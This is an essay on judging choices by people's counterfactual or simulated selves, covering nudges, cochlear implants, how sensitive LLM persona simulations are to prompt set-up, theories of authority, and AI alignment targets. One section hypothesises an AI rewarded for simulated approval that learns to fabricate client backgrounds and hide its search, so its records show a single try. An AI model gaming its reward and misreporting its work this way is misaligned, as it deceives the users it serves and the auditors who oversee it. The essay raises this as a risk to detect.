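The example comes from a debate about nudges, which change how people encounter a choice without removing any options, such as by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asked whether this means their judgment before the nudge or after it. Pettigrew interprets the test as depending on what people would say afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence and reasoned without error, so it also relies on the judgment of a self who doesn't exist.

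The timing matters most for transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines these as experiences that teach someone what she couldn't have known otherwise and change something central about her, such as her core preferences. Suppose a government nudges a man who would rather stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values. The nudge passes the test, yet it seems illegitimate. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test has no unique answer for decisions like this, because "people might be happy with their choices either way". They think considering people's welfare might settle some of these cases, though it may be impossible to compare such different goods.

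A different childhood would change Ana's values at least as much as adopting a child changes a parent's, so her case has the same problem. One remedy Pettigrew discusses is to ask people both before and after the nudge. The sale would then need Ana's own approval as well as that of the woman from the capital. This would stop the company, but only because Ana's refusal could block the sale.

Pettigrew shows that even two approvals may not be enough. In his example, a man values a life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. If he adopts, he will value them at only 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but by adopting he would exchange a life he values at 120 for one he will value at 12. The woman from the capital might likewise be glad that she never had to farm and still be unhappy. The company wouldn't find this out unless it asked how her life was going.

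Pettigrew deals with such cases by weighting past, present and future selves, as he does for other choices that change what people value. Suppose a man now values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. If his present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. Childlessness scores higher only if his present self gets more than about 97% of the weight. Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge this man. If the company included the woman from the capital in such a sum, it could outweigh Ana's preferences by choosing a childhood that made that woman's preferences strong enough.

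### The dispute over cochlear implants

Parents of deaf babies face a similar problem without any simulator. A cochlear implant picks up sound and stimulates the auditory nerve electrically. It doesn't restore normal hearing, but many children who receive one early learn to understand speech and to speak. If parents wait until the child can choose for herself, she is less likely to learn to do either.

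Supporters argue that an implant gives a child access to the language that most people around her use, and so to more schools and jobs. *Do You Hear the People Sing* (2016), an American law article, argues that refusing an implant can be against the child's best interests. The article considers compulsory surgery but finds significant legal and practical problems with it, and proposes instead that children who would have been suitable candidates should be able to sue their parents for economic loss as adults.

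Many Deaf people, who capitalize the word to show that they belong to a community with its own language and culture, don't think deafness needs a cure. One writer published by Gallaudet University, who had deaf parents and attended deaf schools, doesn't feel disabled and would choose to stay deaf because "It is who I am." In Electric Literature's *What Was Lost When My Daughter Gained Sound*, a parent whose daughter had the surgery remembers Deaf protesters holding signs that said deafness is not a disability. Critics also point out that results vary widely. If parents rely on the implant alone and it works poorly, the child may grow up without full command of any language.

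A perfect simulator wouldn't resolve this dispute. It could show the parents the woman their daughter would become with an implant and a school where everyone speaks, and the woman she would become among people who sign. Both women might be glad of their upbringing, and both answers would be accurate, so parents could consult whichever woman supported the choice they already wanted to make. Harman warned Stevie's parents against relying on the gladness they expected to feel, and here the parents could predict gladness whichever way they chose.

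But not everyone approves of their upbringing. The proposed right to sue would be pointless unless some deaf adults regretted their parents' refusal, and some people with implants stop using them. Gallaudet's writer used to oppose implants strongly but has gradually changed position on giving them to young children. Parents can learn more from such people than from those who approve of whatever happened to them, much as Ana would learn more from a city woman who wanted to keep the farm. They can also find out how well living adults in each group communicate, find work and make friends.

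### How much does the set-up matter?

Simulations of real survey respondents show how much control the tool can give its operator. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measured how strongly they believed that people get what they deserve, and the other compared their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins varied the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately. This produced 252 set-ups, most of which a researcher could have defended.

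The two scales had a correlation of 0.26 among the real participants. Among the simulated ones, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the set-up. The set-up closest to the real figure gave 0.24. When Cummins raised its temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses words) from 1 to 1.5 and changed nothing else, the correlation fell to −0.18. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the range, since the results were just as widely spread among set-ups with a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness.

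Cummins then returned to a well-known study in which simulated Americans had reproduced the associations among real voters' attitudes and backgrounds fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 between the simulated and real patterns. Across 53 usable set-ups, that correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A set-up that did very well here had done poorly in the first study, and newer models weren't reliably better than older ones.

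Running one set-up many times doesn't solve the problem. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had ten models play shoppers and asked them about sneakers, using 50 wordings. They split the wordings in half and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. Both halves described the same product, so a standard statistical test should have found a preference only about 5% of the time. With 50 simulated shoppers, it found one more than half the time for seven of the ten models. A wording tends to push many of the shoppers in the same direction, so their answers are not independent.

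Helm and Priebe found that using more wordings of a prompt generally helped much more than repeating the same ones. The model mattered too. When they compared sneakers with boots, a Mistral model favoured sneakers and a Qwen model of the same size favoured boots. So if the company runs one prompt a thousand times, it will learn precisely how often that prompt produces a sale, but a different prompt or model might give the opposite result.

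Sometimes a single sentence about the simulated person determines the answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, had a model simulate a person responding to a costly request, in some versions from someone who had done them a favour. The model always agreed when the prompt described the person as warm and cooperative, but almost never when it described them as sceptical and independent-minded, whether or not there had been a favour. Bose tested only one model and cautions that it may simply have treated the description as an instruction. Even if it did, a company that wants approval could get it from such a model by describing the person as cooperative.

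Other measured effects are smaller. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reworded a prompt without changing its information and scored how well the simulated participants matched human results. The score varied by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the human study. Changing the design of the simulated participants moved it by 3.2 to 24.4 points. Earlier research reviewed in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models' survey answers also depend on the order and labels of the options.

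Wording doesn't always matter this much. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found only small differences between several ways of asking a model to answer consistently. But the model in that test had half of each real participant's answers, which may have left less for the wording to influence. The company has no such answers from the woman in the capital.

### Ten tries

Suppose each of ten set-ups has a 20% chance of producing approval, independently of the others. The chance that all ten produce refusals is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one approval is about 89%. With 21 set-ups, it would be about 99%.

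An approval that the company finds this way is very weak evidence, even about the counterfactual self. Suppose each set-up has a 60% chance of producing approval if the counterfactual Ana would sell, and a 20% chance if she wouldn't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that she would sell should become 75% confident after hearing that a single set-up, chosen beforehand, produced approval. But if the company tried ten independent set-ups and reports only that at least one produced approval, their confidence should rise to just 53%. The company was almost certain to get at least one approval if she would sell, and had an 89% chance of getting one even if she wouldn't.

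Cummins found something similar with real data. Cummins repeatedly split the human participants into two halves and compared how well one half and the simulations predicted the correlation in the other half. On average, only 45.4% of the simulation set-ups predicted it better than the human half did, but at least one did so in 99.7% of the tests. A researcher who reported only the best set-up could therefore make simulations look like better predictors than real people almost every time.

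Real set-ups aren't independent. The company may use one model for several of them, and even different models learn from much of the same text. The same employees may write all the prompts. Suppose there is an even chance that the model leans towards farming or towards the city. If the model leans towards farming, each set-up has a 5% chance of producing approval, and if it leans towards the city, each has a 35% chance. The average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of the ten produces approval falls to about 69%. If all ten always gave the same answer, the chance would be only 20%.

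So ten random but related tries would help the company less than the simple calculation suggests. Agreement among all ten would also be weaker evidence, since they might share a bias. But the company doesn't have to choose its set-ups at random. If moving to the city at six makes the simulated Ana keener to sell, the company can move her at four and then give her a scholarship. Building on each success could raise its chance of finding an approval above 89%.

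### When the AI system is the operator

If an AI system writes the prompts, the same thing could happen without anyone intending it. Developers often train AI systems with rewards, which are scores that make the behaviour that earned them more likely. Suppose the system managing Ana's affairs receives a reward whenever her simulated self approves of its actions. Training would then favour any description of Ana that produces approval, whether or not it is accurate. The system could come to describe its clients as practical people who are open to change, and to invent city childhoods for them.

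Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what its users seem to expect, indirectly supports this worry. Bose cites work that traces sycophancy to training on people's preferences. A real user can notice flattery and object to it, but this system can rewrite the simulated Ana until she no longer objects.

The bias could also be hard to detect. Employees who try ten prompts before getting approval may leave a record of nine failures. An AI system could do most of its searching during training, on thousands of other people, and then write a prompt that gets the simulated Ana's approval on the first try. Its records would show one set-up and one answer. An auditor could discover the bias by comparing the approval rate for the system's prompts with the rate for prompts that someone else wrote, or by checking what the developers rewarded.

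Developers could instead reward the system for accurate predictions about people they can ask. That would remove the incentive to seek approval, but they still could not score its predictions about the woman from the capital.

### Restricting the operator

The company could publish its set-up before running it and promise to report the result. Cummins recommends that researchers who simulate respondents decide in advance on their purpose, their measure of success and, ideally, the set-ups they will compare. This would prevent the company from trying set-ups until one produced approval, as long as it hadn't already tested them in private.

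Fixing a set-up doesn't make it accurate, though. Cummins chose the set-up that best matched half of the 85 participants. Its error in the correlation was 0.003 on that half and 0.381 on the other. The best set-up held up much better in the second study, which used data from 500 people. The company can't even run this check on a counterfactual Ana. Publishing the set-up also wouldn't limit the company's choice of counterfactual. It could commit to the capital and the teachers in advance, knowing what a woman with that childhood is likely to want.

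Ana could choose the simulated Ana's childhood herself. She might ask for an Ana who never got lost in the capital, because she dislikes her fear of cities. That choice would reflect something she cares about, but it would still largely determine the verdict. If she chose another farm childhood, the simulated Ana would probably agree with her, and she would learn little. The company could also influence her choice by offering a menu of childhoods with the capital at the top. Pettigrew cites experiments in which people tended to favour the first option they encountered. Choosing the childhood wouldn't help Ana correct for flaws in the tool unless she knew how models respond to wording.

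Using several operators would make it harder for one interested party to control the result. The company, a farmers' union and a university could each write their own prompts, preferably for different models. Helm and Priebe also recommend repeating a simulated survey on several models before acting on it. But biases that the models share would remain. So would any idea of a good upbringing that the prompt writers share, and they are likely to share one if they all went to university and live in cities. If the union simulates a farm childhood and the university simulates one in the capital, their results may differ even with perfect simulators, and somebody will have to decide between them. The company could regain much of its control if it chose the other operators.

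The remaining remedy is to report the full spread of answers. Researchers can do this with a specification curve, a graph of the results from every set-up they consider reasonable. For Ana, a table could show how often the simulated self sells across many wordings. These figures are invented:

| Altered background | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grows up in the capital with teachers | 90% | 70% |
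| Boards in town from 15 | 40% | 15% |
| Attends the village school until 18 | 10% | 5% |

The two models give different results for the same childhood, so at least one of them must be wrong. Their disagreement makes flaws in the tool easier to see but doesn't correct them, and it wouldn't reveal a bias that both models share. The differences between childhoods could remain even if both models were perfect.

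The average of Ana's table depends on which lives the company includes, because each row describes a different one. By contrast, the set-ups in Cummins's first study all simulated the same real people, and their average correlation was 0.21, quite close to the real 0.26. The average in Ana's table is about 38%. If the company added two more city childhoods with the same results as the first, the average would rise to 55%, and the company could report that the simulated Anas sell more often than not. To decide whether those childhoods belong in the table, someone would have to explain why Ana should listen to women who grew up that way, and that reason can't be found in the percentages.

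## When may an AI system act on the estimate?

Ana's system would have no right to sell the farm without asking her, even if it got an excellent price and enrolled her in evening classes, and a year later she was happier than she had ever been. Similarly, a guilty man convicted by a coin toss has not had a fair trial. A bad outcome doesn't remove authority either. A terrible mayor who won a fair election is entitled to the office, even though his opponent would have done the job better.

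Anyone who wants the system to act on the simulation has to show both that the decision would turn out well and that the system has the right to make it. The most promising argument for that right is a theory on which the right to decide comes largely from getting good results.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers with the service conception, which holds that an authority is legitimate because it helps people do what they already have reason to do.

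Authority in this sense is more than good advice. Suppose an animal-health officer orders Ana to keep her sheep indoors during a disease outbreak. The order gives her a reason to keep them in. It also gives her what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Ana may still think the sheep need grass, but she shouldn't act on that view.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that the officer has to meet:

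1. Ana will act better on the reasons that already apply to her if she follows the officer's orders than if she doesn't. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
2. It matters more that she gets this decision right than that she makes it herself. This is the independence condition.
3. The officer's orders come from an attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her. This is the dependence thesis.

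The officer probably passes, because he knows where the disease has spread and Ana doesn't, he has the health of the flocks in mind, and hardly anyone minds letting someone else decide when their sheep go indoors.

The second condition is Raz's proviso for matters that people should decide for themselves. As Kirby explains it, people partly create what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. Even if a matchmaker with a perfect record might find Ana a better husband than she would, she would still have a reason to choose her own.

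The simulated Ana does badly on all three. The operator never asked her to weigh Ana's reasons, though he easily could. Nobody has shown that people do better by following such simulations than by thinking for themselves. And whether to keep the farm is a clear example of a choice that belongs to the person who has to live with it. A bad enough mistake would outweigh the value of deciding for oneself, but Ana is choosing between two decent lives.

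The theory also gives the simulated Ana no advantage over an accountant or a table of lambing dates just because she is supposed to be Ana. If she did pass, it would be because she was reliable.

Kirby also asks whether the person has to reliably believe that the authority meets the conditions. Raz writes that "to exist authorities must be knowable", but his views on what a government owes to citizens with false beliefs about the good suggest otherwise. Kirby thinks Raz has to choose. If belief is required, people can obey an authority and still rely on their own judgement, because they have judged that it is worth obeying. Without that requirement, a government can have authority over people who sincerely deny that it has any, and Ana's system could have authority over her that she had no way of recognizing.

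### What Ana knows about her own case

Raz makes an exception for experts. A pharmacologist deciding whether to take a drug needn't defer to the law about which drugs are safe. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that this exception is too narrow, because people without expertise can also know that an authority is wrong in their particular case.

In one of Quigley's examples, a government divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and sensibly restricts travel between them. A woman lives beside a boundary, and someone she loves is ill a few streets away on the other side and can't get proper care. She knows nothing special about epidemics, but she knows that nobody had her street in mind when drawing the line. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. If the rule gives her an exclusionary reason, she may not act on what she knows, which seems wrong. If the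 rule has no authority in her case, she can only find that out by thinking the case through, which exclusionary reasons were supposed to make unnecessary.

Raz considered letting people keep their own judgement and count the authority's reasons as, say, 20% stronger than they seem. He rejected the idea because people with no further information would keep making their usual number of mistakes whenever they still disagreed. Quigley replies that people often have further information. He suggests that someone who allows for her own bias might disobey only when she is more than 75% confident, rather than 51%. He would replace exclusionary reasons with a habit of obedience, which saves people from deliberating about everything but gives way when something looks suspicious.

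Ana might treat her system in much the same way. It has data from thousands of farms, so she can order whatever feed it recommends without much thought. When it recommends selling the farm, she should stop and think. A prediction about women in general is even less precise than a travel rule, and much of what bears on her leaving, such as who would look after her mother, is information the model lacks and she has.

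Darwall (2011) objects more fundamentally in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the normal justification thesis gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. Ana's neighbour may be a much better shepherd than she is, and her lambs might do better if she treated everything he said as an order. She would then be foolish to ignore him, but that wouldn't give him the right to order her around or hold her to account for disobeying. If Darwall is right, a perfect record wouldn't give an AI system that right either.

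Similar doubts arise about governments. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound outcomes can't fully explain the authority of democratic decisions, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* finds the normal justification thesis inadequate as a test of political legitimacy. The same point applies to Ana's household, even though it isn't a democracy, since the decision is hers partly because the farm is hers.

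### What should the system aim at?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend or ought to want, ask a version of the same question. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes six possible aims for an AI system. Each would lead Ana's system to treat the farm differently.

| Target | What the system follows | What it might do |
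|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal words "don't sell the farm" | Give the farm away |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant by those words | Keep the land in her hands |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she wants | Refuse a third offer because she refused two |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Sell if the loan she overlooked would change her mind |
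| Well-being | What is best for her | Sell if she would be better off elsewhere |
| Moral values | What it morally ought to do | Consider what she owes her mother and the neighbours |

The list doesn't include the preferences of the woman from the capital. Informed preferences come closest, but they are what Ana would want if she had better information, not what she would want if she had had a different childhood. A system that aimed at Ana's well-being could use the simulation as evidence, though the simulation might be inaccurate.

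Below the first two rows, the system increasingly has to work out for itself what Ana wants or needs. Even inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability that a person makes a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is how much she expects to value the result and β is how reliably she picks what she values. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best option.

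If keeping the farm is worth 2 to Ana, selling it is worth 1, and β is 1, she will keep it with a probability of e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. Another woman, for whom keeping is worth −2 and selling −1, and whose β is −1, tends to choose whatever she likes less. Multiplying her values by her β gives the same exponents, so she also keeps the farm about 73% of the time. Ana's refusals fit both descriptions equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that even a preference for simpler theories can't rule out the possibility that a person systematically acts against their own preferences.

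Nobody seriously thinks that Ana is like this, but we have to assume that she isn't, because her record can't show it. Anyone who wants her land can assume instead that her upbringing has taught her to choose against her own interests. She can't refute this by refusing again, because that assumption already explains her refusals.

That is one reason to distrust interference that relies on inferred wishes. People usually don't welcome it, and it is rather insulting for them to hear that their own words are only a symptom. At worst, "this is what you really want" is a cover for control. Carlsmith discusses a related worry in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, that humanity's growing power over nature is always the power of some people over others. Lewis contrasts old birds that teach young ones to fly with a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. In his view,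 the old birds answer to the same standard as the young, while the poultry-keeper answers only to his own purposes. Likewise, a friend who urges Ana to study can give her reasons, and she might convince the friend that they are bad, whereas the company from the last section is only looking for a simulated Ana who agrees.

Obeying a person's instructions doesn't rule out control by someone else either. If Ana's brother stands behind her and controls what she types, a system that follows her instructions exactly is doing what he wants.

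### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should target preferences at all. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and between situations. If Ana wants to keep the farm in May and to be rid of it after a wet week in February, a system instructed to satisfy her preferences can't determine from that instruction what to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should negotiate them.

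Human roles already work like this. A farm manager may buy feed without asking, but must tell the owner about any offer for the land and is not allowed to accept one. These rules would determine what Ana's system should do about the sale, so no one would have to find out what she would have wanted if she had grown up in the capital.

The proposal has drawbacks. The company would also want a say in the norms, and it could afford better negotiators than Ana. Professional norms can be paternalistic, as they were when doctors commonly kept cancer diagnoses from their patients. And some roles still depend on preferences, since a good surrogate has to ask what the patient wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they mean to open up a research agenda, not to prove any one thesis. Still, norms for roles can settle who decides when two estimates of Ana's good conflict, which the estimates themselves can't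 do.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as his constituents would, or a trustee, who votes for what he judges best. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his judgement to their opinion would betray them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in each role in *From Delegates to Trustees*.

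Researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with varied backgrounds. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then cast votes for each person on policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, and policies where they don't, such as immigration and the minimum wage. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well each possible outcome would serve the person in the short and long term, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote.

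In one version, a model gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for six successive periods of five years. The formula multiplied each period's score by a discount factor once for every period before it and added the results. For Ana, a model might score keeping the farm at 70 in every period, and selling it at 30 in the first, 50 in the second and 90 in each of the other four. If later years count as much as early ones, selling has the higher total, 440 to 420. With a discount factor of 0.5, keeping has the higher total, about 138 to 97. Whoever sets the factor can therefore decide the result without changing the model's estimates.

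Weighting the votes towards long-term interests generally brought them closer to the experts' position on policies where experts agree. Average support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, the weighting brought the votes closer to the model's default position, which is how the model voted when it had no person to represent. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

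The change was much greater for some groups than for others:

| Simulated voters | Agreement with the model's default as delegate | As trustee, weighted towards the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

*Contested policies only.*

The study can't show that trustees make wiser decisions on policies where the experts agreed, because every model's default already matched the experts on all of those policies. The trustees may have considered each voter's interests more carefully, or they may have voted for the model's default, which would have produced the same shift. The voters were also imaginary, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody could ask them whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or the trustee had served them well.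 The models are now old, but the two larger ones generally shifted more than the smaller ones, so there is little reason to expect the problem to go away by itself.

These trustees had the voter's own life story. Ana's system would judge her interests partly from an invented life, so it would have even less to keep it from falling back on the model's opinions. Ana, who left school at 15 and has never earned much, also looks more like the voters whom the trustees moved furthest.

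### Four things the system could do

An estimate that is too weak to justify selling a farm may still be a good enough reason to discuss the sale. The table lists four uses of the simulation, from least to most intrusive, and what each would require.

| Use | Accuracy | Authorisation | Contestability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing it when Ana asks | Honest about how uncertain it is | Her request | She can question it, change it or close it | Nearly complete |
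| Offering it unasked | Good evidence that such simulations help people like her | A general permission that she can withdraw | One refusal is enough to stop it | Limited if it hurts her |
| Using it as a default when nobody can ask her | Better than the alternatives at predicting what she would accept | Her earlier instruction, or a court | Someone who knows her can object before anything happens | The system picks steps she can undo |
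| Acting against her stated wish | Strong evidence of serious harm, from outside the simulation | A court or emergency powers | A prompt, independent hearing | Temporary measures only |

The system may show Ana the estimate if she asks, because adults may read what they like. She has probably wondered many times who she would be if her parents had moved, and seeing one answer could help her notice a wish she has never taken seriously. The best argument against showing it is that a voice so like her own may persuade her more than the evidence warrants. A sentence such as "I'm so glad I got out" could stay with her for years, even if the model would have written the opposite on its next run. To reduce that risk, the system could show her several versions, including one from the capital who longs for a farm. Her request to see the estimate doesn't permit the system to do anything more, such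 as call a buyer.

**When she hasn't asked.** There is a good case for telling Ana about options she hasn't asked about, but a poor one for bringing up the simulated self. People can't ask about possibilities that have never occurred to them. The women in Nussbaum's example began to see their lack of clean water differently only after a government programme raised the subject. The system can tell Ana that a college two hours away admits adults without school certificates, what it costs, and who might rent the land meanwhile, all without mentioning the simulated self. If a better-educated Ana delivers the news, the message implies that the actual Ana would know better had she been raised properly. The system also chooses the moment, and a message she would shrug off in June may affect her very differently on a lonely evening in February.

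If Ana is in a coma and bills arrive, somebody has to decide what to do about them. Relatives often guess wrongly, which is the argument for using predictions. That argument favours predicting what the actual Ana would want, because her wishes from before the accident are still the ones that count. The simulated Ana from the capital could have a role only if the actual Ana had given her one, for instance by writing, "If I can't answer, ask what I'd want if I had finished school." The system would then be following Ana's own instruction, just as it would if she had told it to toss a coin.

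How confident the system has to be depends on what Ana can undo when she wakes up. Suppose an unwanted sale would be five times as bad for her as missing a wanted one. If *p* is the probability that she would want to sell, selling is the better bet only if *p* is greater than 5 × (1 − *p*), or above about 83%. If the system can lease out the land for a year instead, and an unwanted lease is only half as bad as missing a wanted one, the probability that she would want the lease only has to be above a third. These figures are invented, and passing the threshold would still not give the system permission. But they show why a mediocre predictor could reasonably arrange for a neighbour to graze the fields but should not sell them.

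People have already used simulations of particular individuals in real decisions. In May 2025, at the sentencing of the man who killed Chris Pelkey in a road-rage shooting, an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video in which Pelkey appeared to forgive his killer. Pelkey's sister had written the words. The judge praised the video and imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, though it isn't clear that the video made a difference. The video was meant to represent Pelkey as he had actually lived. There seems to be no reported case of anyone basing a decision about a person on a simulation of that person with a different upbringing.

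The case for acting against a person's stated wish is strongest when someone else's cruelty lies behind the wish. For example, Ana's brother might control her money, read her messages and hit her when she talks about leaving. If she then tells the system that she wants to stay and sign half the farm over to him, doing as she says would carry out his plan. He has already interfered with her choice, so deferring to it isn't neutral, and if she gets away she may wish that somebody had stepped in sooner. Deprivation can support a similar argument, since respecting a woman's preference does little for her if she starves herself so that the men can eat.

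Courts take this kind of argument seriously. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a case about an elderly couple and the son who lived with them, England's Court of Appeal held that courts can protect adults who have the mental capacity to decide but can't choose freely because someone else is coercing them.

However, the argument barely depends on the simulated Ana. An adult can pull a child out of the path of a car without asking what she would have wanted after a different childhood, because the danger is plain. In Ana's case, the evidence of danger is the bruises, the messages and the bank statements. A simulation could even make matters worse. An Ana who had never been afraid of her brother would leave tonight. The actual Ana may know that he is most dangerous when he thinks she is leaving, and may be saying that she wants to stay because he is listening. Changing her background in the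 simulation removes the experience that taught her this.

Overriding someone who has lived under another person's control also has a downside, because it puts her under someone else's control. So anyone who interferes should aim to give the decision back to her. The system could delay the transfer for a week and find a safe way to put her in touch with a lawyer or a refuge, while a court decides whether she needs more protection. Once she is safe, someone can ask her again. If she still wants the farm, the case for interfering is mostly gone, even if she would never have wanted it without those years of abuse.

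Ana can also authorise some interference in advance. She might tell the system on a good day, "If I ever ask you to transfer land to my brother, wait a week and ring my aunt." Delaying the transfer would then go against her current request but follow her own earlier instructions, which she gave knowing what her brother is like.

### What the law says

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The same article bans systems that do similar harm by exploiting vulnerabilities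 due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

A company that ran ten simulations of Ana, hid the nine that refused and used the tenth to persuade her to sell at half price could well be breaking this rule. Showing her an honest simulation at her request would not break it. An inaccurate simulation that everyone involved believed was accurate is harder to classify, because it might mislead her badly even though nobody meant to manipulate her.

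Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

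Organisations can't necessarily avoid the article by having a person sign off on the result. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, if a bank called in Ana's loan because a simulation had marked her as someone who would rather sell, having a clerk approve the decision might not exempt the bank. It is less clear how the article applies to an assistant that Ana herself has engaged to act for her. Property law protects her better there, because an agent normally can't sell land without the owner's authorisation.

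Article 22 doesn't require anyone to show that the simulated Ana resembles the woman Ana would have become. If a bank officer reads the simulation, considers it and decides for himself to call in the loan, the decision is no longer solely automated, even if he gives the simulated Ana's preferences as much weight as the machine would have.
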